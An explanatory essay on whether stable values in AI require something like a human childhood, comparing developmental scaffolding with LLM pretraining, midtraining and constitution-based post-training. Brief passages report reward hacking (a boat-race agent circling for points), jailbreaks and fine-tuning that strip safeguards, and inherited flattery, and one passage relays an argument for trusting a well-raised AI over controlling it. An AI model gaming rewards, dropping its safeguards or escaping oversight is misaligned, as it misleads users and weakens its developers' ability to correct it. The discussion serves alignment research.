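# Do stable values require a childhood, or does childhood only compensate for biological limits?

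## Childhood and AI training compared

People acquire much of what they care about while growing up. Over about two decades, a child learns to tell the truth, share, keep promises and care when others are hurt, mostly among a few adults who feed, protect and correct the child. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, acquires its behaviour through training, without parents, a maturing body or schooling. Developers adjust the numerical settings of a very large network until it predicts text well, then train it further to respond as they want.

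Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on goals people would endorse, disagree about how much the difference between childhood and AI training matters. Some think childhood is what makes human values last. Others think it compensates for the limits of a young animal, and that machines do not share those limits. The dispute draws on developmental psychology at least as much as on computer science.

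### Scaffolding

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term "scaffolding" to psychology for help that lets a child finish a task that would be "beyond his unassisted efforts". In the study, a tutor gave this kind of help to 30 children aged three to five as they fitted 21 wooden blocks together into a pyramid. The tutor let each child do as much as it could alone, offered verbal help before physical help, and chose the next step based on how the child had just done.

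In teaching, scaffolding is support that a tutor withdraws once the learner can manage without it. Pea, who had been a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory in the 1970s, reports in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004) that the 1976 account of scaffolding only implied this withdrawal. Collins, Brown and Newman named it "fading" in 1989. Pea nonetheless treats fading as part of the definition. When the support is never withdrawn, he speaks of "distributed intelligence", in which the person and the support perform the task together, as when someone does with a computer what nobody could do without one.

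His distinction also applies to values. Suppose a girl learns from her mother not to take her brother's sweets. If she still leaves them alone when her mother is out, the support has faded and something in the girl has replaced it. She still depends on that support if she leaves them alone only while her mother is in the room.

Pea complained that researchers had stretched the term "scaffolding" until its meaning was unclear, and applying it to a whole childhood stretches it further. In that broad sense, developmental scaffolding means the temporary conditions that support a child's learning: slow growth, attachment and staging.

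Children grow slowly, taking years to gain an adult's strength, reach and understanding. A two-year-old who hits another child does little harm, and he will hear "we don't hit" a few hundred times before he is strong enough to injure anyone seriously.

Attachment is a young child's lasting bond with the particular caregivers they turn to for safety. A boy who breaks a vase and lies about it finds that his father minds the lie more than the broken vase. The boy starts to mind the lie too, though he might not have if a stranger had caught him.

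Staging means giving a learner simpler material or demands first and harder ones later. Parents stand beside a toddler when they ask her to hand back a toy. They ask a seven-year-old to own up to a teacher by herself, and they expect a teenager to keep a friend's secrets but to judge when one is too dangerous to keep.

Of the three, only staging is close to what Wood and his colleagues observed. No tutor sets the pace at which a child's muscles grow, and parents do not bond with an infant as a teaching technique. Most adults stay attached to their parents after they stop depending on them, so attachment does not exactly fade either. The examples above illustrate where each condition might help a child learn a value, but they do not show that the child could not have learned it otherwise.

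### How a language model is built

Developers used to build a language model in two stages, pretraining and post-training, but they have recently added stages between them (Wolfe, 2026, *Notes on Midtraining*). In pretraining, the network receives an enormous body of text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Each error leads to a small adjustment of its settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model whose developers also release its training data, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

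Unlike a childhood, pretraining has almost no stages. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually shuffle the text at random because this keeps the process simple, lets many processors work in parallel and helps the statistics converge. A nursery rhyme may therefore come right after a court judgment on fraud. The paper also sketches a staged alternative for teaching honesty, which would start with plain definitions, move on to historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and then present hard dilemmas from journalism, medicine and law.

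Pretraining also lacks attachment, because a bond needs two particular parties and pretraining supplies neither. The text contains many quarrels, confessions and reconciliations, but the model takes part in none of them. Aydin and colleagues describe the result as a "mixture of personas", a composite of everyone who contributed to the text, with no single "I" to whom anything happened.

Slow growth has a less clear counterpart in AI training. The network usually has its full size from the first step, so nothing in it corresponds to a maturing brain. Its abilities do grow gradually, however, and during pretraining it can only predict text, so, like a baby, it can hardly injure anyone. The resemblance ends when training does, because the finished model can go to millions of users at once with all its abilities, without first spending years clumsy and supervised as a child does.

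Midtraining is a shorter phase on selected data. In *Olmo 3* it takes 100 billion tokens, roughly a sixtieth of the pretraining total. Another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, then extend the length of text it can handle. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the phase as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, while preserving general competence. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* similarly finds in its experiments that the benefits are largest in fields far from ordinary text, including code and mathematics, and proposes that midtraining works by giving post-training a better starting point.

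Midtraining is the nearest thing to staging in the standard process, and *Olmo 3* uses the term "data curriculum". But the curriculum moves from general to specialised text, not from easy moral demands to hard ones, and its order depends on which skills the developers want next. The pyramid tutor chose each step based on what the child had just managed. Midtraining also adds nothing that resembles attachment, and it involves no slow growth because the network is already full size.

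Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind that scores well. In the version that made chatbots usable, the scores came from human judgements. *Claude's Constitution* describes an alternative that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted early on. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles. Then, during reinforcement learning, an AI system judges the model's answers by the same principles.

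Post-training faintly resembles attachment, since parents also give approval and disapproval. But human raters are many and anonymous, the model does not turn to them when something goes wrong, and when an AI system does the judging there is no caregiver at all. Because children grow slowly, they are told not to hit long before they can do damage, whereas a model has most of its abilities before anyone begins to correct its conduct. Developers can stage post-training by choosing the order of tasks, but they usually do this to raise skill. Post-training also has no standard counterpart to fading, the gradual withdrawal of support. The corrections stop when training stops, and the filters and instructions that surround a finished product may stay permanently.

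The phases of training have become less distinct. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and more ambitious constitution. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reported that it was meant to train the model to reason about values in unforeseen situations. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic now uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training material. In related research, Anthropic took a model fresh from pretraining and trained it on machine-written documents, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is, and then briefly on chat transcripts, mainly to teach it the format of a conversation. Many parents would recognise this order, in which stories come before responsibilities, but the resemblance does not show that it works for the same reason or that it works at all.

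People who favor the analogy disagree about which part of this process corresponds to childhood. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, compare the network's design and pretraining to what nature gives a child, and the later alignment training to upbringing in the family and education in society. On this view, today's models already have a kind of childhood, though a brief and odd one. Aydin and colleagues place the formative years in pretraining, because that is where a model picks up most of its patterns of reasoning and whatever values the text contains. Internet text would then be the model's upbringing, and alignment training would come after its formative years.

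### Turing's child machine

The comparison between childhood and AI training goes back to the start of the field. Turing (1950) proposed the "imitation game", which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in written conversation, and ended by asking how someone might build such a machine. He guessed that a program of about a billion binary digits would be enough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be discarded. He thought a faster method was desirable.

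Turing thought it would be quicker to program a child's mind and educate it than to program an adult's. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the state at birth was simple, like a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, programmers could write that part and teaching would supply the rest. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as it does with a human child. The first attempt would probably fail, so the experimenter would try another child machine and keep the better one. This process would resemble natural selection but be faster, because an experimenter who can find the cause of a weakness can also guess how to fix it.

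So Turing recommended childhood as a way to save labour. He did not claim that a mind needs a childhood to have values or for those values to last. The sixty programmers would produce the same kind of adult mind, only more slowly. His proposal also omitted much of human childhood. He accepted that the machine might lack legs and eyes, citing Helen Keller as proof that education needs only some form of two-way communication. He did not require a bond with a caregiver, and he defined reward and punishment without assuming that the machine felt anything. A reward signal makes whatever preceded it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes it less likely. Modern reinforcement learning uses the same principle.

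Turing held that rewards and punishments could be at best a part of teaching, because a pupil who learns from nothing else receives no more information than the number of signals given. A child who had to discover a poem that way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give instructions in a language. A written constitution is a fair modern example of one. Mossakowski and Grass, who want developers to hand over control to AI systems gradually, as parents do with children, are therefore not quite right when they write that education for Turing meant only rewards and punishments. In Turing's own example, however, the pupil learns through the second channel to do its homework because teacher says so. This shows obedience, but leaves open whether the pupil would care about anything once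 the teacher had gone.

Two of Turing's passing remarks bear more directly on values than his proposal to educate a child machine does. He expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He also wrote that learned processes never give completely certain results, since "if they did they could not be unlearnt". So an observer may see good conduct without knowing what produces it or how easily further training would remove it.

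### Why the human case matters

Humans are the only known general intelligences, and many of them develop broadly benign values. They care about some other people for those people's own sake, and they mostly refrain from harming the rest. Much of this is learned, since children have to find out what counts as a lie, a theft or a betrayal where they live. Humans therefore show that a general intelligence can learn benign values. Aydin and colleagues, though wary of relying on intuitions that treat AI models as people, also note in a footnote that humanity is the only class of examples for aligning a general intelligence.

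How much the stability of human values should reassure us about AI depends on what produced it. If childhood did, we can infer less from the human example about systems trained without one, just as we can infer little about unvaccinated people from the good health of vaccinated people. If childhood only got a slow, fragile and ignorant learner through its early years, the example applies better to AI, and engineers can look for the part of human learning that makes values stable and leave out the rest.

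Influences other than childhood may also explain human decency, and some of them act on adults. *Alignment is social* describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as how to get self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others, a problem that continues into adulthood. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that AI systems remain free of the social norms and institutions that constrain people. Law, reputation and the need to get on with neighbours do not fade, so they are not scaffolding in Pea's sense. If they account for most of human decency, then the human case is weaker evidence for stable inner values than it seems, with or without a childhood.

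Power also complicates the comparison. Most people have lived among others about as strong as themselves, and few would trust the character of someone who from infancy could end any quarrel by destroying the other side. But human care does not always depend on a balance of strength. Parents have almost complete power over a newborn and generally use it kindly, and some people give up meat for the sake of animals that could never repay them.

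An agent has stable values if it keeps caring about the same things through new situations, later learning and pressure to change. There are two competing views on whether stable values require a childhood, and each has stronger and weaker forms because childhood could be "essential" in several senses.

The necessity view is that stable values cannot form without developmental scaffolding or something that serves the same function. A system trained without either might behave well for a long time, but its good behaviour would be liable to break down under adverse circumstances, further training that conflicted with it, or pressure from a determined user.

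According to the constraint view, the structured support children receive as they develop compensates for biological limits: an immature brain, a vulnerable body and scarce data. On this view, developers of an AI without these limits can omit that support and still give it lasting values.

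## What "essential" could mean

Someone who calls childhood "essential" to having values could mean any of four things:

- The ownership claim: having had a childhood is part of what it is to have values of one's own.
- The strict claim: no learner can reach stable values without a childhood.
- The substitute claim: every learner needs the work that childhood does for humans, but a functional substitute, meaning a different mechanism that does the same work, will serve.
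- The humans-only claim: childhood helps humans and is optional for other learners.

The strict claim is the strong form of the necessity view, and the substitute claim is the weaker form. The humans-only claim is the constraint view. The ownership claim is not about stability, although people easily confuse ownership with stability.

The earlier example of the boy who lied to his father about a broken vase shows how the three claims differ. If the strict claim is true, a machine cannot become reliably honest without somebody whose disappointment it minds. If the substitute claim is true, the machine needs some experience that ties honesty to something it already cares about, and a father is only one way to supply it. If the humans-only claim is true, the boy needed his father because he was four and could not work out how lying damages trust. A system that has read thousands of accounts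 of betrayal might not need a father or any substitute for one.

### Literal childhoods and substitutes

Much of the disagreement arises because one person argues for the substitute claim and another hears the strict claim. Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, asks readers to imagine an AI whose training is "analogous to a human childhood in all of the relevant ways", perhaps with a loving mother and peers to play with. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, at first answered as if Viteri meant an actual household. He wrote that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there, and that a language model has no body with which to live a child's life. Viteri replied that a body was probably irrelevant. He also had not claimed that childhood was the only route to good values. He expects competition to favour cooperative minds eventually, but too late to protect people from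 the first powerful AIs.

Byrnes also objected that children play with each other because they want to, and that this desire comes from the child's brain, not the household. Viteri's scenario therefore assumed a learner with suitable motives. The objection applies equally to a real childhood and a substitute for one.

Aydin and colleagues invite the same misreading, since they speak of "raising" a model and compare it to a child who needs a stable environment. Their sample training text includes a conversation in which a grandfather explains that kind people receive kindness, and an "I" agrees with him. An existing language model would invent such scenes, and the new model would learn to predict them. The scenes would be a functional substitute for a childhood, and an easy one to produce if it works. But Aydin and colleagues report no experiments, so it remains a conjecture that invented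 conversations can have the same effect as real ones. They also set the ownership claim aside, since they treat the choice between "genuine personhood" and "a stable simulation" as a philosophical debate that need not delay the engineering.

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) reject the literal reading. They take from Turing the lesson that intelligence can result from structured development, not that AI should "imitate children literally". They write moral values as explicit properties in order of priority, and a program checks each possible action against them. Protecting life ranks above truthfulness, so if an attacker asks where someone is hiding, the program ranks lying above telling the truth. Drechsler and Plump want these checks to be used both during a model's development and afterwards, when it chooses actions. The checks on its actions would never be phased out, so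 they could keep a system's conduct steady without giving it stable values of its own.

Turing is harder to place. He accepted substitutes within education, since other children would make fun of a machine at school and it would have to be taught some other way. But he recommended education only to save labour, which makes it optional and puts him closer to the humans-only claim.

Some people propose a literal upbringing for AI. Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* discusses a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues, who would first install human-like social instincts in an AI and then raise it in a loving human family.

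The substitute claim becomes unfalsifiable if anything that stabilises values counts as a substitute for childhood, because every system with stable values would then have had one. Its supporters have to specify beforehand what a substitute must do. They might say that slow growth lets a learner make its mistakes while they are still harmless, that attachment gives it a reason to care how someone else responds, and that staging builds each lesson on one it has already mastered. A system that kept its values after training that did none of these things would then be evidence against the claim. Supporters of the humans-only claim can similarly make it trivially true by defining childhood in terms of features such as nappies and milk teeth, which nobody would think a machine needed.

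### Duplicates without a past

An exact adult duplicate tests the ownership claim, because it has everything an adult has except the history. Davidson imagined one in a 1987 essay, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This "Swampman" walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

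Davidson argued that Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and cannot mean "house" by the word "house", because he never learned it in connection with houses. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts at all. If that is right, Swampman has no values either.

Even so, Davidson's argument does not support the ownership claim. In a footnote, he allows that an artificially created object could come to think. He says Swampman "simply needs time" to build up causal connections with the things he talks about. Davidson does not say how long that would take, but Swampman would have an adult's body and habits from the start. He lacks a past, and a few months of ordinary life would begin to give him one.

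Nothing in the story implies that Swampman's conduct would be less stable than Davidson's. If Davidson would have refused a bribe, Swampman would refuse it too, because their brains are identical and the offer is the same. He would presumably also hold out as long if the briber persisted. Anyone who accepts Davidson's view may hesitate to call this honesty, at least at first, but could still rely on it.

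The philosopher Alfred Mele has written about similar beings, which others call "instant agents". In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) returns to Athena, a character he introduced in 1995, who comes into existence by magic with her beliefs, desires and values already in place. In his minimal sense, valuing something means being motivated towards it and believing it good. Mele is not sure that Athena is possible, but he argues that if she is, nothing prevents her from holding her values autonomously from her first moment.

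Mele also imagines "minutelings", which live for at most a minute. Scientists grow a cloned human body for years without letting it wake, then give it a real person's complete psychological profile, including copies of their memories. He thinks a minuteling could have beliefs and values even if Davidson is right about Swampman, because its mind comes from a real person's mind and not from a coincidence. He takes no position on whether it would be morally responsible for what it decided in that minute.

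A copied language model is a real case of much the same kind. A model's weights, the numerical settings adjusted in training, are stored in a file. Anyone with the file can copy it, and developers run many copies at once. No copy has gone through training, yet given the same input, each produces the same range of answers with the same probabilities as the original. The same further training would also change it in the same way. The copy's values are therefore as stable as the original's. Like a minuteling, the copy owes its state to a real history that happened to something else.

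An agent's stability at a given moment, then, depends on its current state and on what happens to it next. Its past matters because it produced that state. This counts against the ownership claim as a claim about stability, but not against the strict claim. Swampman is created by a miracle and the copy by duplication, so neither shows that a learner could reach the same state without a childhood. Still, if a model needed a long upbringing, developers would have to provide it only once, because they could then copy the model, whereas parents must raise each child separately.

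### Authentic values and lasting values

Historicists about moral responsibility reply that the past matters in itself, because values that reached an agent in the wrong way are not the agent's own. Mele defends a version of this view. In his central example, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally nice. Someone gives her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent, and she acts on them the next morning. Mele judges that she is not morally responsible for what she does. He opposes Harry Frankfurt, who held that if a person wholeheartedly stands behind a desire that fits with the rest of her mind, it makes no difference how she came to have it.

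Historicists need not require a childhood. Mele requires only that manipulators have not recently reversed values for which the agent was herself responsible. Athena meets that condition because she has no history. Other historicists, such as John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, do require a certain kind of past. They think agents must have taken responsibility for how they act by coming to see themselves, based on evidence, as fair targets of praise and blame. Mele doubts that this self-image must come from experience to help make an agent responsible, and even if it must, an adult Swampman could acquire it.

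Ordinary children are also an awkward case for historicists, since nobody chooses their first values. Michael McKenna, quoted by Mele, calls it "just dumb luck" what values small children start with. McKenna proposes in *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* that a history requirement should apply to developed agents but not to toddlers. Mele disagrees about manipulated children. He argues that a nice little boy who wakes up with a rascal's values should not take the blame, partly because the boy had already begun to shape his own conduct by learning from its results.

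Whoever is right, these arguments concern authenticity, meaning whether the values belong to the agent and whether praise or blame is fair, not how long the values will last. Mele's own cases show that an agent's values can have either authenticity or stability without the other. Athena can shed any of her values at will, yet he sees no bar to her holding them autonomously. The woman with the killer's values may hold them so firmly that she cannot bring herself to act otherwise, but he still does not hold her responsible.

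Authenticity could affect stability indirectly. Someone who discovers that others implanted her values may start to reject them, and an AI system might react the same way to an account of its training. But people also abandon their childhood religion when they realise they would have had a different one if born elsewhere, so an upbringing does not protect values from this kind of discovery. How often such discoveries unsettle values is a question for psychologists and AI researchers rather than theorists of responsibility.

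### Forming values and keeping them

A childhood might be necessary to form values but not to keep them, as concrete needs a mould only until it sets. Or the values it forms might last only while friends, laws and habits support them.

Byrnes argues both sides of this for a future AI that, like a person, would keep learning after its release. He first says its designers should mostly forget about its childhood environment, because the AI will settle into whatever suits its built-in motives and the world it lives in, just as grown children who move to a distant city often drop their parents' ways. He then calls this picture oversimplified. People from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and an AI might take irreversible actions or rewrite itself before later experience had worn away its early values.

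*Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, recommends teaching an AI values in stages, as its abilities grow, until violating them becomes "mentally intolerable" for it. The paper accepts that such values may still fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in humans. Forming values is therefore a separate problem from keeping them, and experiments on when in training a model should learn its values need to test both. Good behaviour at the end of training shows only that the values have formed. To learn whether they will last, researchers have to try to dislodge them.

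People also confuse what is necessary with what is sufficient. A well-loved child who grows up to embezzle from a charity shows that a good childhood is not sufficient for honesty, but not whether anyone could become honest without one. Similarly, wild animals that stay dangerous after people raise them lovingly at home show only that such an upbringing is not sufficient. A dependably kind adult who had no caregivers as a child would be evidence that a good childhood is not necessary for kindness.

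Byrnes guesses that a loving family would probably be sufficient for an AI with the right built-in drives, but doubts that it would be necessary. The same distinction applies to current AI systems. When a model's good behaviour collapses under pressure, its training was not sufficient, but what it lacked could be something other than a childhood.

### By-products that become useful

People who call childhood an artifact of biological limits may mean that it arose because of those limits, or that it now does nothing but compensate for them. The second claim does not follow from the first. In evolutionary biology, *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) distinguishes why a feature arose from what it does now. The paper reserves "adaptation" for a feature that natural selection built for its present role, and introduces "exaptation" for a useful feature that evolved for another role, or for none,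 and took on its present one later.

One of their examples comes from Darwin. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the gaps between them help the head through the birth canal. Darwin thought the gaps might even be "indispensable" for birth. But young birds and reptiles have the same gaps and only need to break out of an egg, so he inferred that the gaps arose from the way skulls grow and that mammals later benefited from them. A by-product of growth may therefore have become necessary for mammals to survive birth.

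A feature can also keep its old role after it takes on a new one. Gould and Vrba describe a hypothesis that bone evolved as a store of phosphate, which active muscles need, and only much later came to support the body. Human bone still does both. Childhood could likewise have begun as the time a large brain takes to mature, and now also be the time when people acquire a conscience.

That possibility defeats a quick argument for the constraint view, but it is not evidence for the necessity view, because many by-products never acquire a use. Childhood's origin still matters a little, because if natural selection did not shape it to form lasting values, we have one less reason to expect it to be good at forming them. Gould later insisted, in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, that biologists must always separate the causes of a feature's origin from its current usefulness.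 Finding out what childhood does for values therefore requires looking at what happens when parts of it are missing.

Even a part of childhood that humans cannot do without may be unnecessary for other learners, either because something else can do its job or because they don't need that job done. Birds need feathers to fly, but bats generate lift with wings of skin instead. Gaps in the skull help a human baby through the birth canal, but a chick needs no substitute for them because it never passes through one. The substitute claim is that a machine learner is like the bat, and the humans-only claim is that it is like the chick.

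### What each claim predicts

Evidence from people cannot settle the disagreement between the substitute claim and the humans-only claim, because severe deprivation could damage a child's values whether every learner needs the work of childhood or only humans do. Settling it would take evidence from learners without human limits. If upbringing turned out to matter little for adult values, the strict and substitute claims would lose most of their support, but if it mattered a great deal, the humans-only claim could still be true. In the table, "childhood" means slow growth, attachment and staging, and "the work" means whatever supporters of the substitute claim have named in advance.

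| Claim | What one would observe in people | What one would observe in AI systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: no learner reaches stable values without a childhood | People who had no caregivers do not form lasting values, whatever else they had | Every system trained without a childhood loses its values in new situations, under later training or under pressure | A single system with stable values and no childhood |
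| Substitute: the work is necessary, but another mechanism can do it | Deprivation harms values less where something else did the same work | Systems whose training does the work keep their values; otherwise similar systems do not | Stable values in a system whose training did none of the work |
| Humans-only: childhood helps humans and is optional for others | Deprivation may harm values, because children are immature, vulnerable and short of experience | With enough data and ability, systems keep their values equally well with or without the work | Instability that persists despite more data and ability, and disappears when training does the work |

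## The argument that stable values need a childhood

Supporters of the necessity view rarely set it out as an argument. Their proposals suggest one with four premises:

1. Attachment gives a child a reason to adopt another person's standards.
2. Values acquired early shape how the child organises what it learns later.
3. Staging keeps each moral demand within the child's grasp.
4. Values built up in this way are harder to remove than values added to a finished mind.

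Suppose a boy learns at four not to laugh at his cousin's stammer, because his grandmother minds when he does. At nine he reads a story about a bully and takes the victim's side without thinking about it. When he is fifteen and his friends start mocking a teacher's accent, he would have to rethink much of what he knows about people before he could find it funny.

All four premises are empirical. Psychologists can study premises 1 and 3 directly in children. Premises 2 and 4 are harder to test on people, because nobody has observed a human mind that developed fully before it acquired values. People who apply the argument to AI usually assume both, although developers could test them by giving two similar models the same values at different points in training.

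The conclusion also depends on a fifth premise, that only this process or an equivalent one can make values last. Supporters almost never state it. Without it, the other four premises show at most that childhood is a good way to get stable values.

### Pleasing a parent and sharing a standard

The case for premise 1 starts from a weakness of rewards. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes how the economist Joshua Gans gave his daughter a dollar every time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She started forcing water into her brother to earn more. AI systems trained by reinforcement learning do much the same. In 2016, one was supposed to win a boat race but was rewarded for points in the game, so it learned to leave the course and circle a harbour forever, collecting bonus items. Parents do use incentives, Christian writes, but as a short-term tactic,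 "certainly not the foundation of care". Premise 1 offers the child's care for the parent as a better foundation.

Another of Christian's stories complicates premise 1. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, so she tipped them back onto the floor and swept them up again for more praise. She cared what her father thought, as the premise requires, but she did not yet care about a clean floor. Attachment gives a child a reason to please someone, but something else has to turn that into a reason to keep the standard when there is nobody to please.

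Mossakowski and Grass propose "autonomy-supporting parenting" as a way to bring about that change in an AI. Developers would begin with strong guidance and hand over decisions gradually, starting in limited areas. They would maintain the relationship through dialogue and negotiation, aiming for values that the system has made its own rather than mere compliance. Mossakowski and Grass borrow this last aim from Alfie Kohn, a writer on parenting, who holds that children have to work out ideas such as fairness for themselves, with help. In practice, developers would negotiate a model's constitution with it, consider its preferences when they reward it, and discuss updates with it beforehand.

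Mossakowski and Grass predict that a system raised this way would be more stable, less inclined to deceive or to exploit its rewards, and better at making decisions in situations that neither its training data nor its rules covered. They have not tested these predictions, but they describe one system, Cade, whose operator already worked in roughly this way. Cade consists of four cooperating agents built on Claude. At first its operator approved everything it did in the outside world, and over about three months he let it do more on its own.

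Cade also kept a log of occasions when habits from Claude's training conflicted with positions Cade had written down for itself. According to the log, Cade followed the trained habit six times without noticing at the time, and held to its own position once. Mossakowski and Grass offer Cade as proof that developers can practise this kind of parenting, but leave open whether Cade's values have become its own. Seven entries in a system's log about itself are very weak evidence, but they hardly support premise 4, since Cade mostly followed its trained habits over the values it had developed under guidance. The habits also had an advantage, because they were in the network itself, while Cade's positions were in text files that it reread at the start of each session.

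### Values that children may reject

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* (2023), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that people have always faced the alignment problem with their children. Each generation has to raise independent beings who share its values but can also change or reject them. Children need that freedom because their world differs slightly from their parents'. Caregivers, she says, pass on what earlier generations learned and give children a protected place to experiment and invent new goals. She contrasts care with a contract, in which each side gives up something to get something. A father caring for a helpless baby instead extends his own interests to include the baby's.

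Gopnik's picture fits the necessity view less well than it seems to. If a daughter drops her father's contempt for foreigners, Gopnik can count that as successful caregiving, even though the father's value has not lasted. A supporter of the necessity view could answer that a deeper value did last, such as the daughter's sense of fairness, and led her to reject the contempt. That may be true of some families, but it changes premise 4 to the claim that childhood fixes a few deep values firmly and leaves the rest open. Gopnik does not claim this. She says only that the goals people invent have by and large served the whole human community, "at least, so far".

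Learning to care also doesn't determine what someone will care about. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) builds on Gopnik's work and holds that caregiving aims to produce people who can themselves care about things. But he treats caring as morally neutral, and points out that drug cartels care about their operations too. A boy who grows up in a close and affectionate crime family may have very stable values. So even if all the argument's premises are true, developers who gave an AI a childhood would still have to get the content of that childhood right.

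### Weaving values into knowledge

Aydin and colleagues offer the most detailed account of how premises 2 and 4 could be true of a language model. They propose five changes, all to the text used in pretraining:

- *First-person perspective.* A single "I" observes everything. Before the text of a novel, the model would read: "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*. Let's start: 'Call me Ishmael.'"
- *Lived experience.* Facts arrive as things that happened to the "I". It learns about forestry from a kind grandfather, who talks about looking after the land as he explains it, and not from an encyclopedia entry.
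- *Social interaction.* The "I" takes part in scripted conversations as a student, a friend or a relative.
- *Scaffolded data order.* Simple material comes before complex material.
- *Early commitment to values.* The text reflects a chosen set of values from the first token onward.

Aydin and colleagues rely mainly on the "I" to make values stable. They expect it to tie the model's skills, knowledge and values together, because everything the model learns passes through it. That would make the skills hard to use against the values. They hope for models that "couldn't even function without adhering to their baked-in values". They also think developers might not need to write those values out as rules, since children often become decent without being able to recite any.

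They ran no experiments of their own and rely mainly on failures of the present method, which adds values after pretraining. They compare this to "putting lipstick on a pig" and cite how easily users can jailbreak a model, meaning talk it out of its safeguards. Mossakowski and Grass similarly cite a 2024 finding that further training on 340 examples was enough to remove the safeguards added through human feedback. These failures show that some values added late were weak, but not that the same values would have been stronger if developers had added them early.

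The proposal also relies on the values it calls superficial, because an existing model would write the training text and pass its own values on to the new model. Aydin and colleagues consider this safe because nobody would be trying to manipulate the older model while it wrote. That is a reasonable answer to deliberate attacks, but the older model may also have faults that appear without one. If it flatters people, the grandfather in its stories may flatter the "I". The new model could then learn to flatter, and if Aydin and colleagues are right about early values, that habit would be harder to remove.

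### Civilising a wild model

*Bounded Alignment* makes the same complaint about current practice in stronger terms. It compares training a model on huge amounts of text and correcting it afterwards to civilising an adult raised by wolves, and considers the model's case worse because the model already has vast knowledge. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a child raised by wolves has had no human company, whereas a language model has read more human conversation than anyone could hear in a lifetime. Pretraining is more like being raised by everyone at once, so the model has missed out on consistency.

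Beyond a new set of training texts, the paper recommends building AI systems to be more like animals, with inborn characteristics that make them easier to teach. The values a system learned at each stage would then limit its choices at later stages. The paper gives the example of a child who learns to avoid tantrums and is likely to become a more responsible adult. That is plausible, but it does not show that the early lesson caused the later responsibility, because a calm temperament could explain both.

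Staging can also be justified without premise 3. Mossakowski and Grass point out that if developers hand over control gradually, the first failures happen while the system can do little damage and people can still recover. A developer could accept this without believing that the order of lessons affects what a system ends up valuing. Similarly, an employer might give a new employee a small budget before a large one to limit possible losses, without expecting the small budget to make the employee honest.

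*Bounded Alignment* also argues that stability will matter more in future, because its author expects advanced AI systems to keep learning throughout their existence. Any "factory settings" for good behaviour could then fade, or the system could deliberately discard them. But lifelong learning threatens values learned early as well as those learned late. The argument therefore depends on values learned in stages being different in kind from factory settings, which the paper claims on the grounds that people acquire a conscience in stages. The paper accordingly sets a human standard for AI systems, which is that they should behave acceptably almost always, towards almost everyone, and that people should expect no more of them than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

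### Experience that cannot be rushed

Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about "digients", software creatures that live in a virtual world, start out knowing practically nothing, and learn from their owners over many years. At one point researchers copy digients that can already read, leave them on private islands with books and teaching software, and run the islands at high speed in the hope that a civilisation will develop. The digients keep to their school timetable out of habit for a while, but every group in this first trial eventually goes feral. Derek, who is raising two digients, is not surprised. He thinks that "complex minds can't develop on their own", and that feral children and orphanages have already shown this.

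Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, reads the novella as a challenge to the idea that developers can reach human-level intelligence by making existing systems bigger. She quotes another owner, Ana, who says that the common sense people gain from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". Stinson also draws the lesson that if people have parented an AI well and given it real experience of social life, perhaps they should trust it to make its own decisions instead of trying to control it.

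Chiang decides what happens to his digients, so the story is not evidence about real learners, but it helps clarify the claim about experience. Ana is talking about common sense, which a system could have plenty of without caring about anyone. Language models have also acquired a good deal of common sense from text within months. Stinson's example was GPT-4, whose philosophy papers she called banal but passable, and later models are far more capable.

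Even in the novella, some experience can be sped up. New digients need a few months of their own time to learn to see and move, but the company runs them fast enough that this takes about a week. It slows them down only when they start learning from people, who cannot be sped up. So the story suggests that a digient cannot skip the experience, but not that the experience has to take twenty years.

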